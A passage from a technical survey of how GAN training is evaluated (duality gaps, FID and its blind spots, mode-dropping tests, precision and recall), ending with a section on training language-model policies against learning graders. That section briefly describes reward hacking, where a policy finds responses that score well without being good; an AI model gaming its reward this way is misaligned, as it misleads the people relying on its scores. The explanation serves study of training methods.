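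With λ = 0, the second term doesn't depend on the current discriminator. It is the lowest one-sided loss that any generator could reach, so the proximal gap is the one-sided loss minus this constant. Raising λ moves the proximal gap gradually towards the ordinary duality gap. If the one-sided loss follows image quality better than the full gap does, the proximal gap with a small λ should too.

The experimental results are consistent with this. The researchers trained a WGAN and a GAN with spectral normalisation on three data sets and computed how each gap correlated with FID during training.

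| GAN | Data | Correlation of ordinary gap with FID | Correlation of proximal gap with FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN with clipping | MNIST digits | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| WGAN with clipping | CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| WGAN with clipping | Celebrity faces | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| Spectral normalisation | MNIST digits | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Spectral normalisation | CIFAR-10 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| Spectral normalisation | Celebrity faces | 0.64 | 0.93 |

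The ordinary gap's correlation of 0.29 on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the 0.93 that Grnarova and colleagues found for a GAN with spectral normalisation on the same data. The searches were of similar length, about 100 steps in the newer study and 150 in the older one. The newer study used simpler networks, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. Relying on the 0.93 for a new model without checking it would be unwise.

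The proximal gap has an extra setting, λ. For the trained WGANs, the gap stayed close to zero for every λ from 0.01 to 1. It rose sharply above about 10 on CIFAR-10 and faces, but only at about 10,000 on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model was much closer to an ordinary equilibrium. A small λ is therefore safer, but the search takes more computation because the discriminator has further to move at every generator step. The researchers left open how to choose the best λ and how to make values comparable between different GAN losses.

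They also objected to using the one-sided loss alone, because it can't show whether the game has reached an equilibrium and because its minimum differs between types of GAN. The first objection matters little if you only want a good generator. The second matters more when the generator can't match the data, because the lowest reachable loss is then unknown. The proximal gap partly shares this problem, because its second term also comes from an imperfect search.

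### Training on the gap, and later uses

If the gap measures progress, one could train the networks to reduce it directly. *Generative Minimization Networks* (Grnarova, Kilcher and colleagues, 2021) does this with a ten-step estimate of the gap. Both networks then minimize the same quantity, as in ordinary training, instead of working against each other. In the θψ game, the estimate ks(θ² + ψ²) has its minimum at the equilibrium, so gradient descent goes straight there instead of circling.

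The proof that training on the gap converges quickly assumes, among other things, that a perfect generator exists and turns each noise input into its matching real sample, so it doesn't cover games without an equilibrium. Once the networks are trained on the gap, it is also no longer an independent measure, and training might lower the ten-step estimate without lowering the true gap.

More recent work uses the gap mostly outside image GANs. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (Sanyal, Sidahmed and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove a convergence guarantee for LookAhead, a method that runs an ordinary optimiser for several steps and then moves only part of the way from the starting point to the endpoint. With suitable settings, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps in a class of games that includes the circling game. The guarantee applies to the average of all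 the parameter values visited, and it requires a payoff with a much simpler shape than a GAN's.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the gap to image generators trained on preferences. The payoff compares two generators, and the gap measures how far a generator is from one that no rival can beat.

*Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026) proposes the sum of the two players' possible gains, which it calls the "game gap", as a check on a method for estimating channel capacity, the most information that a channel can carry. In that game, the equilibrium payoff is the quantity of interest, and the current payoff can't differ from it by more than the gap, so a small gap means that the current payoff is a good estimate. The same bound holds for a GAN but is of little use, because the equilibrium payoff of a GAN that can match its data is always −1.386. In both cases, the guarantee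 covers only the kinds of network that the two players can use, and it requires a good search for each player's best response.

*UCD* (2025) avoids the search. It studies GANs that generate images of a requested class, in which the discriminator scores an image together with a class label. Near an equilibrium, the discriminator should be able to classify images by comparing its scores for different labels. With a state-of-the-art GAN, the correct class was among the discriminator's three highest-scoring labels only 10% of the time and among its ten highest only 20% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign of a poor equilibrium. This test takes little computation and doesn't depend on the type of loss. However, low accuracy only suggests that the discriminator differs from the one theory predicts at equilibrium, and doesn't show how much either network could gain by changing.

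## What does the Fréchet Inception Distance detect, and what does it miss?

Every measure so far depends on an opponent, either the current discriminator or one trained for the test. The alternative is to compare generated samples with real ones using a separate network, trained once on another task and then frozen. Because this network doesn't change, its measurements are comparable across training steps and generators. The best-known measure of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which was also used to assess the duality gap.

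### The Inception Score

FID had a predecessor, the Inception Score, based on a network called Inception that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, Inception outputs a probability p(y|x) for every class y. Averaging these over all the generated images gives p(y), and the score is

exp(average over x of KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y)))

The Inception Score is high if Inception assigns each image to one class with high probability and the images cover many classes. If every assignment has probability 1 and the images are spread evenly over ten classes, the score is 10. But a generator that made only one picture per class would also get 10, because the score doesn't measure variety within a class.

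Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that the Inception Score also ignores the real data, and they proposed FID to fix this. A generator trained on bedrooms could raise its Inception Score by making dogs and cars as well.

### How FID works

To compute FID, a program passes the real images through Inception and records the 2,048 numbers, or features, that the network produces just before it classifies each image. It does the same with generated images, usually 50,000 of them. For each set it computes the mean of the features, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

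FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. This is a squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians (bell-shaped distributions) with those means and covariances. Unlike the earth-mover distance that WGANs estimate, it charges for the square of the distance moved.

With a single feature, the formula shrinks to

(μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)²

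where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A generator with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5 gets 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. A generator that has collapsed to the single value 0 gets the mean exactly right but scores 4, so FID can detect lost variety.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging a set of celebrity photographs in six ways: adding random noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls, or black and white specks, and replacing some of the photographs with ImageNet pictures. FID rose with the amount of damage in all six tests, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or improved. This is good evidence that FID detects obvious damage to real photographs, though generators may make subtler mistakes.

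They also used FID to decide when to stop training, which the discriminator's loss can't show. They computed it every 1,000 updates for their DCGANs and stopped when the best models' FID no longer fell. In some runs it started to rise again. The best FID on celebrity faces was 12.5 with separate learning rates for the two networks and 21.4 with the same rate for both.

### Different data with the same mean and spread

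FID compares only means and covariances, so it can be zero for two very different distributions. Suppose the real data are −1 and +1 in equal parts, which gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator that produces a standard normal distribution matches both, so its FID is 0. Yet about 90% of its samples are more than 0.1 away from any real data point, and its most common output, around 0, never occurs in the data. The earth-mover distance is 0.54, and the JSD is ln 2.

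Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) generalised this construction in *MIND*. They showed how to exactly match the mean and covariance of any distribution of features using at most two points per feature. For Inception that is at most 4,096 points, however varied the original images were. The points are sets of feature values and need not correspond to actual images, but the researchers also used the idea to lower FID without visibly changing the images.

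Their replacement, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), projects the features onto several hundred random directions. Along each direction, it sorts the real and generated values, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. In the example above, this average is 0.40 instead of 0. When averaged over all directions, MIND is zero only if the two distributions of features are identical. With MIND, 5,000 images were enough to reliably separate a model's output from real images, while FID needed more than 10,000.

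### The number of images matters

Even a perfect generator gets an FID above zero, because the mean and covariance of a finite sample differ from the true values. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. The same face generator scored 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, 8.31 with 10,000 of each and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. In the same paper, switching from the TensorFlow copy of Inception to the PyTorch copy lowered that last score from 5.30 to 3.69.

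Using the same number of images for every generator isn't enough to make FID scores comparable, because the error also depends on the generator, as Chong and Forsyth showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2020). With N generated images, the error is about K/N, where K differs from one generator to the next. This is partly because random error in the generated mean inflates the first term of the formula by the total variance of the features divided by N, which raises FID more for a generator with more varied features.

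Chong and Forsyth trained two DCGANs of identical design and found that which one had the better FID depended on the sample size. They suggest computing FID at several sample sizes N, plotting it against 1/N and extending the line to 1/N = 0. When they used 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, the prediction was very accurate.

Computing FID from more images doesn't remove the variation between training runs, though. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that FID varies by 1% to 2% between runs of the same model that differ only in their random seed, and recommends treating any gap below about 2% as inconclusive.

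### Seat belts and bow ties

Inception learned its features to recognise ImageNet classes, and ImageNet has no class for people or faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most. These were usually outside the face, where Inception had detected a seat belt or a bow tie.

They then tested how far FID could fall without the images getting better. Without changing the generator, they generated 250,000 faces and adjusted a weight for each one to make FID as low as possible. Then they drew 50,000 faces according to those weights.

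FID fell 66%, from 5.30 to 1.78, but the faces looked no better. Those with the highest weights had about as many visible flaws as those with the lowest. The same distance computed with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, fell by only 4%.

This can happen by accident. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared StyleGAN2 with Projected FastGAN, whose discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet. The two had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN's faces were more distorted. People had preferred StyleGAN2's faces in an earlier study, and StyleGAN2 also scored better on the CLIP distance. Presumably, training against Projected FastGAN's discriminator led the generator to reproduce the ImageNet features that FID measures.

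Despite these flaws, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues called FID "highly dependable" for monitoring the convergence of a single training run. Problems arise when engineers use it to compare different designs or training methods. This makes sense because many of FID's errors are similar for successive copies of one generator. FID is therefore more useful to someone who only has to choose among those saved copies.

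### Copying the training set

A generator that only returned random images from its training set could not make new ones. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) tested how FID would rate such a generator in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*. They compared a penalised WGAN trained on CIFAR-10 with the training set itself, scoring both with FID and with a critic trained from scratch for the purpose.

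| Measure | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against training images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 0.51 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| New critic, training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| New critic, test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

FID can't detect that a generator has memorised its training images, even when the test images are held out, which is the usual defence against memorisation. The training images are real photographs, so the means and covariances of their Inception features are close to those of the test photographs.

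Any measure that can be estimated accurately from m samples, including FID, will give nearly the same score to a generator that has memorised m² good samples as to one that can produce endless new ones. A draw of m samples from m² stored images usually contains no repeats, so it doesn't reveal the memorisation.

A critic can do better than the Fréchet Inception Distance because it uses far more images, including 25 million generated images in one test. If a generator had only 50,000 stored images, each would appear about 500 times, and the critic could learn to recognise them.

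Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz also measured how many memorised photographs it takes to beat a GAN trained on small ImageNet pictures. It took 32 on the Inception Score, 1,024 on FID and more than a million on the new critic. They expected the GAN to make at least 100,000 distinguishable images, so the 1,024 photographs got a better FID with about a hundredth of the variety, presumably because they were real.

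The new critic has its own bias. It was trained with the same kind of loss as the GAN, which may partly explain why it rated the GAN well above two other kinds of generator. It can also memorise the test images, but this seems manageable because, across 64 GANs, scores computed with 10,000 test images correlated strongly with scores computed with 1.29 million.

This experiment also partly fills a gap left by Bai and colleagues, who tested new critics only on synthetic data. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz trained a new critic after every 2,000 steps of a GAN's training on 32×32-pixel photographs. The critics' score fell steadily throughout training on both training and test images, but it stayed clearly higher on the test images, which showed that the GAN was overfitting.

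### What people use now

FID is still the standard measure in 2026, but researchers increasingly report other measures alongside it. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026), for example, uses the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) because it avoids FID's Gaussian assumption and sample-size bias. KID uses a cubic function of image features to compare how similar images are within the real and generated sets with how similar they are across the two sets.

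A cubic function detects only differences in the first three moments (the averages of x, x² and x³). For the data at −1 and +1 these are 0, 1 and 0, and a standard normal distribution has the same three, so KID is also zero in that example. KID also misses whatever Inception's features miss. When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reweighted their faces, KID fell by 87.5%, more than FID did. A version that compares all moments fell by 88.1%, so for this problem the choice of features matters more than the formula that compares them.

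Other measures change the features. The Fréchet Wavelet Distance replaces the network with wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's detail at different scales, but *APEX* (2026) objects that it keeps the Gaussian assumption. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses six networks. For each network, it divides the generated images' distance from the training set by that of real validation images. It then averages the six ratios, so the validation images themselves would score 1.

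Real validation images have an FID of 1.68, and several recent generators score lower, which would make them better than real photographs. On the six-network ratio, the best generator that Yang and colleagues tested at the same image size scored 1.89, which is worse than real images. They also asked people to choose between generated and real images, and people preferred the real ones, in agreement with the ratio. However, the ratio keeps FID's Gaussian assumption and depends on which six networks one picks.

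FID can also get worse when another measure improves. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in steps, and more steps usually give a better image. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes a case where more steps raised the images' score on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, but also raised FID, for which lower is better. Lee and Kim split FID into contributions from separate directions in feature space. Two thirds of the increase came from one direction, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single object. The images were becoming simpler than the reference photographs, so FID had detected a real difference rather than a loss of quality.

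FID can get worse when a model does what its makers want. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) trains image generators to earn a higher reward, which moves them away from the original data by design. In one setting, FID rose from 4.05 to 17.52. An engineer can't tell from a rising FID whether such a model is improving or breaking down, because the reference data no longer represent the goal.

### Training on FID itself

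For years researchers tuned their models to get a low FID, but hardly anyone used it directly as a training loss, because each update would have needed tens of thousands of images. Yang and colleagues avoided this by keeping running averages of the features' means and covariances and computing gradients only for the current batch. Their best FID was 0.72.

They also trained copies of one small generator to lower the same distance, computed with different networks. The last column gives the ratio for CLIP, which none of the copies trained on.

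| Features used in the extra training | FID | CLIP ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.30 |
| Inception | 0.81 | 21.07 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 10.84 |
| SigLIP, Inception and MAE | 0.94 | 9.81 |
| Real validation images, for comparison | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Training on Inception cut FID by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. Training on SigLIP more than doubled FID but halved the CLIP ratio. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from images and captions, so some of their agreement may come from that similarity. But Yang and colleagues found that the copy with the lowest FID didn't produce the best-looking images, and that copies trained on newer networks produced objects with better structure.

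With longer training, FID and the CLIP distance can move in opposite directions, which Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call "Fréchet hacking" in *AdvFD*. Between steps 50,000 and 75,000 of one run, FID fell by 29.4% while the CLIP distance rose by 8.5%. They also froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though the noise was plainly visible.

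They attribute this to the fixed blind spots of a fixed network, which a generator will find if it trains against that network for long enough. So they added a network that keeps learning. It adjusts its features to make the distance between real and generated images as large as possible, while the generator is trained to reduce that distance. On one small generator, this lowered the average ratio for three networks not used in training from 8.45 to 6.03. Freezing the extra network made the results worse than leaving it out.

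The learning network could also exploit its training objective by multiplying all its features by a large number. Gao and colleagues had to rescale the features to prevent this. Without the rescaling, FID rose from 1.00 to 10.69.

The learned distance is therefore as hard to interpret as a GAN's loss, because it also depends on an opponent that keeps changing. The evidence that the images had improved came from the three networks not used in training.

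## How can one tell that a generator has dropped part of the data?

A generator can fail by making poor samples or by leaving out part of the data, and a single score such as FID doesn't distinguish the two failures. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) compared two GANs trained on handwritten digits, both with an FID of 49. One made clear digits but left out some of the ten, while the other made poor versions of all ten. FID had the same problem with real photographs from CIFAR-10. When the reference data contained five classes, a set with only four of them had about the same FID as a set with all five plus a sixth.

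Looking at the samples may not help either. Dropping modes generally makes samples look better, as Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) point out in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, because the generator can concentrate on the most typical images. Also, nobody can tell from 50 pictures which of 1,000 kinds are missing.

### Counting known modes

Researchers who build the data themselves know what it contains, so they can check whether a generator reproduces all of it. In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) used a ring of eight Gaussian clusters and a grid of 25. They drew 2,500 samples from each generator and called a sample good if it lay within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster's centre. They counted a cluster as found if at least one good sample landed in it.

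A standard GAN found only one of the ring's eight clusters, yet 99.3% of its samples were good. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the true distribution itself scores lower, at 98.9%, because a few real points always fall outside the limit. On the grid, the unrolled GAN found 23.6 of the 25 clusters on average, but only 16% of its samples were good because it scattered them so widely.

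Stacked MNIST is a harder version of this test. Each image has three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 equally common combinations. A separate classifier identifies the digits in about 26,000 generated images, and the researchers count how many combinations appear at least once. Huang and colleagues tested R3GAN this way.

Three remedies for mode collapse made the test well known. An unrolled GAN updates the generator by taking into account how the discriminator would respond over its next few steps, so the generator gains less from placing every sample at one point. VEEGAN adds a network that turns images back into noise. PacGAN shows the discriminator several samples at once, either all real or all generated, because a lack of variety is easier to spot in a set. For example, if the real data are half A and half B and the generator makes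 only A, the JSD is 0.216 for single samples and 0.380 for pairs.

| Experiment | Combinations found by a standard GAN | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues, discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 30.6 | 327.2 (ten unrolled steps) |
| Metz and colleagues, discriminator half the generator's size | 628.0 | 817.4 (ten unrolled steps) |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 99 | 150 (VEEGAN) |
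| Lin and colleagues | 78.9 | 1,000 (PacGAN with pairs) |

The counts depend heavily on the networks, so they are hard to compare between papers. Metz and colleagues found that a standard GAN of reasonable size covered all 1,000 combinations without any remedy, so they shrank the networks to make the test difficult.

The count also doesn't show whether the generator makes each combination in the right proportion. A combination made at a tenth of its correct rate still has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 26,000 images. Researchers therefore also report the KL divergence between the generated and real shares of each combination. The standard GAN that found 99 combinations had a KL divergence of 3.40. If it had made those 99 equally often, the value would have been ln(1000/99) = 2.31. An even spread over about 33 combinations would give 3.40.

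Nobody knows the list of modes for ordinary photographs. Class labels are a poor substitute, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't use them for CIFAR-10 because a single class contains too much variety. Even with digits, Sajjadi and colleagues found two GANs that had both collapsed to making only 1s, but one also made tilted 1s, a difference that a count of digits would miss.

Metz and colleagues started from real photographs and searched for the noise input that made the generator's output most similar to each one. A poor match suggests that the generator can't make that kind of image. They compared four versions of a GAN whose samples looked equally varied. The standard version gave the closest match for 0.63% of the photographs, and the version with ten unrolled steps gave it for 61.09%. However, the search compares images pixel by pixel, which may favour generators that make blurry images.

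When the modes are known, a count of the ones the generator produces is easy to interpret. A discriminator's loss can settle while hundreds of modes are missing. The duality gap can reveal that something is wrong, but a count also shows which modes the generator has dropped.

### The birthday test

Arora and colleagues proved that a generator can produce only a limited number of distinct images and still have output that a discriminator of limited size cannot tell from real data. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) then tested whether this happens in practice by estimating how many distinct images a generator can produce. The test uses the birthday paradox, the fact that a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday.

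The researchers generate a batch of images, and a program picks out the 20 most similar pairs. A person then checks whether the two images in any pair are practically the same. By repeating this with new batches, the researchers find the batch size at which about half the batches contain a duplicate.

Suppose the generator makes N different images equally often. A batch of m images contains about m²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the chance of finding no duplicate is about e^(−m²/2N). Setting this to one half gives

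N = m² / (2 ln 2)

For m = 400, N is 160,000/1.386, or about 115,000.

For a DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, a batch of about 400 samples had a 50% chance of containing a duplicate, which implies that the generator could produce about 115,000 distinct faces. Arora and Zhang used the rougher estimate m², where m is the batch size, and got 160,000. Both figures are below the roughly 200,000 faces in the training set. Batches of 640 contained a duplicate 90% of the time, which implies about 89,000 faces, fairly close to the first estimate. A GAN variant called ALI needed batches of 1,000 to reach a 50% chance, which implies about 720,000 faces. The duplicates didn't closely resemble any training image, so the generators had not simply memorised the data.

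The number of distinct images a GAN can produce may differ a lot between classes. For a GAN trained on CIFAR-10, a batch of 50 was enough to find near-duplicate cars, while finding near-duplicate ships took a batch of 500. That implies about 1,800 distinct cars, fewer than the 6,000 in the data set, and about 180,000 distinct ships.

Arora and Zhang judged the duplicates by eye themselves. Lin and colleagues later repeated the test on faces, with three reviewers deciding by majority vote. They used 20 batches of 1,024 faces for each GAN and tried four sizes of discriminator. From the smallest discriminator to the largest, duplicates appeared in 100%, 42%, 86% and 65% of the standard GAN's batches, and in 33%, 0%, 0% and 17% of PacGAN's. Packing made duplicates less common at every size. But the standard GAN's figures don't show the steady trend Arora and Zhang had found, in which variety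 grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off.

The formula assumes that all images are equally likely. In general, the test estimates 1 divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. If one image makes up 10% of a generator's output and the rest never repeats, the estimate is only about 100, even though the generator can produce far more than 100 different images. Its fault is that it produces one image too often.

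A more serious limitation is that the test never compares the generated images with the real ones. A generator that produced images of many different men but no women would pass, and so would one that produced random static. The test also needs sharp images. Arora and Zhang could not apply it to variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator, because the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same.

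So the birthday test can detect that a generator repeats itself even when the discriminator does no better than chance, but passing the test is not evidence that the generator covers the data.

### Precision and recall

Comparing generated and real images directly can separate poor samples from missing ones. Sajjadi and colleagues did this with two numbers, precision for the quality of the samples and recall for how much of the data they cover. With p as the real distribution and q as the generated one, q has precision α at recall β if

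p = βμ + (1 − β)ν_p and q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_q

for some distributions μ, ν_p and ν_q. Here μ is what the two have in common, ν_p is what the generator misses and ν_q is what it makes but shouldn't. If the real data form two equal clusters and the generator reproduces only one, μ is that cluster, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. In less simple cases many pairs of α and β are possible, and the result is a curve.

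Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) reduced the curve to two numbers, precision and recall, in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. Like FID, their method uses the features a fixed network computes from the images. Around each generated image they draw a ball that just reaches its kth nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around a real image. They used k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

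Precision and recall together can reveal omissions that don't show up in FID. For BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli, FID was good but recall was very low. Real lemons look rather alike, so missing most of their variety raises FID only slightly.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) proposes two replacements, density and coverage, which use only the balls around real images. Coverage is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Density is the average number of real balls that a generated image falls into, divided by k.

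A small example shows why the change matters. The real data are the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, 101, 102, 103, and k = 1. The generator misses the second cluster and produces −0.3, 0.2, 0.7, 1.2, 1.7, 2.2, 2.7 and 3.2. In a second case, its last point is a stray sample at 60 instead of 3.2.

| Generated samples | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All near the first cluster | 1 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
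| One replaced by a stray sample at 60 | 0.88 | 1 | 1.63 | 0.5 |

The stray sample's nearest generated neighbour is at 2.7, so its ball has a radius of 57.3 and contains the whole missing cluster. Recall rises to 1 even though no generated sample is within 39 of that cluster. Coverage stays at 0.5 because the balls around the real points are small.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case in which a generator that makes only the two training images furthest apart gets a precision of 1 and a recall of almost 1.

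Outliers inflate recall with real generators too. When Naeem and colleagues gradually added StyleGAN's most unusual images to its more typical ones, recall rose by more than 11% on faces and 15% on bedrooms, while coverage rose by less than 2%. An outlier among the real images can inflate precision in the same way, because any unrealistic generated image inside the large ball around it counts as realistic.

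They also started with ten equal modes and slowly shifted the generator's output towards one of them. Recall didn't fall until that mode made up 90% of the output, while coverage fell gradually.

Coverage also has a known expected value for a perfect generator. With such a generator, each of a real image's nearest neighbours is equally likely to be real or generated. The image is uncovered only if its k nearest neighbours are all real, so expected coverage is about 1 − 1/2^k, or 0.97 for k = 5. In the researchers' test with two identical bell-shaped distributions, coverage was 0.97, but recall was only 0.67.

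These measures can distinguish cases that the discriminator's loss cannot, such as the improving and collapsed GANs in the bedroom experiment. The balls around copies of a single image have almost zero radius and would contain few, if any, real images, so the collapsed GAN's recall would have been close to zero.

### How far can one trust recall and coverage?

Coverage is not very sensitive to imbalance. If a generator makes one kind of image r times as often as it should, the argument above gives a coverage of 1 − 1/(1 + r)^k for that kind. With k = 5, halving the kind's share lowers its coverage only from 0.97 to 0.87, and cutting the share to a tenth lowers it to 0.38. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) makes the same criticism, noting that a few generated samples can lie inside many real balls. In a test in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall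 Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), coverage stayed at 1 while the researchers made the generated samples steadily more varied.

Recall can rise even as the variety of generated images shrinks. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, imitates mode dropping by removing more and more of the generated images. The remaining images are further apart, so their balls grow, which can raise recall. Coverage fell as expected with all twelve sets of features tested.

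Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) ran the broadest check in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*. They put six pairs of measures, including both pairs described above, through 14 simple tests with known answers, and every measure failed many of them. A high value is therefore weak evidence unless someone has checked the measure on similar data. The tests are artificial and some use tables of numbers rather than images, so a measure that failed may still be useful for some purposes.

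Whether a measure detects missing data also depends on the features it uses. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) tests the family of measures that KID belongs to by deleting half of the largest of ten clusters. The default versions detected the deletion only because it shifted the average, and they missed it once the researchers cancelled that shift. With the shift cancelled, a more adaptive version detected the deletion in 0 of 20 runs with one feature network and in 50 of 50 with another.

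Researchers still use precision and recall. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists a recall of 0.28 on ImageNet for a version of BigGAN, 0.53 for a later GAN and 0.57 for a diffusion model. BigGAN had the highest precision of the three, at 0.87, which fits the usual view that GANs make good images with too little variety.

### Training a classifier on generated images

Generated images that are as good and as varied as real ones should be equally useful for training another network. Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) built two tests on this idea in *How good is my GAN?* For GAN-train, they train a classifier on generated images and measure its accuracy on real ones. For GAN-test, they train it on real images and test it on generated ones. Both need labelled data and a generator that can make images of a requested class.

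Missing variety lowers GAN-train, because the classifier is tested on real images unlike any it was trained on. It doesn't lower GAN-test, so a generator that made only one perfect image per class would still score very well on that measure. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Source of images | FID | GAN-train | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.4 | 69.4% | – |
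| GAN with spectral normalisation | 15.6 | 45.0% | 59.4% |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 15.6 | 26.7% | 40.4% |
| PixelCNN++ (not a GAN) | 141.9 | 4.8% | 27.5% |

The two GANs have the same FID, but one is far more useful for training a classifier. People didn't see the difference, choosing the better GAN's image in 230 of 500 comparisons. A classifier could often recognise PixelCNN++'s images but learned almost nothing from them, which suggests that they lacked variety.

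GAN-train can also fall because the images are poor or the generator mixes up its classes, so a low score should be read alongside GAN-test. Shmelkov and colleagues tried both measures on altered sets of real CIFAR-10 photographs. Replacing up to 20% of the pixels with black and white specks hardly changed GAN-train but cut GAN-test from 82% to 15%. When they kept only 5,000 of 50,000 slightly noisy photographs, GAN-test stayed at 95% and GAN-train fell from 91% to 80%. FID rose only from 27.1 to 29.6 with that loss of variety.

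Another test is to train a classifier on increasing numbers of generated images and see when its accuracy stops rising. Extra images help the classifier only if they add something new. For the best GAN tested on CIFAR-10, accuracy stopped rising at about 15,000 to 20,000 images. This gives a rough idea of how much useful variety the generator has, without searching for duplicates.

The particle physicists who trained a GAN on jet images had used much the same test, and it detected a shortfall that their discriminator's output did not show. The test would not have detected a generator that merely copied its training set, because a classifier trained on the copies would do as well as one trained on the originals.

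## How closely does a policy trained against a learning grader resemble a GAN?

Some developers now train language models in a loop much like a GAN's. A policy writes responses, a grader scores them, and training alternates between the two. How far the GAN findings apply depends mainly on what the grader learns to tell apart. If it learns to tell the policy's responses from a teacher's or a human's, the setup is nearly a GAN. If it learns to tell right answers from wrong ones, both networks can succeed at once, and a falling grader loss means something different than it would in a GAN.

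### How a policy learns from scores

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to earn a higher reward, which here is the grader's score for the policy's response to a prompt. Each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually train the grader once and then freeze it, but the policy may then find responses that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. In co-training, the grader keeps learning from the policy's latest responses, partly to correct such scoring errors.

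A common way to update the policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and the grader scores each one. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The update makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

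Suppose four responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the grader added 3 to every score, or multiplied every score by 10, the advantages would stay the same. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the proof. If each score r becomes ar + b, where a is positive, the mean m becomes am + b and the standard deviation is multiplied by a, so a and b cancel.

*DeepSeekMath* also describes an early form of co-training. An old reward model may not be good enough to supervise an improved policy, so the researchers kept training the reward model on the policy's newer responses, mixed with 10% of older data.

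### Learning to imitate a teacher

Adversarial imitation began with robots and simple control problems. Ho and Ermon (2016, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*) trained a discriminator to tell an expert's actions from the policy's, and rewarded the policy for actions the discriminator classified as the expert's. They showed that, with an optimal discriminator, this reduces the JSD between how often the policy and the expert take each action in each situation. So the discriminator's loss has the same meaning as in a GAN, and again only if the discriminator is optimal.

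Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied the idea to text. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose responses they could read but whose word probabilities they could not. A smaller model, the student, acted as the policy. For each prompt, the discriminator scored the teacher's response and the student's, and its loss on the pair was

ln(1 + e^−d)

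where d is the teacher's score minus the student's. This is the same relativistic loss that R3GAN uses, except that the two samples in a pair answer the same prompt.

The student's reward is the raw score of its own response, which makes the game similar to a GAN with the non-saturating loss.

### The reward depends on the policy

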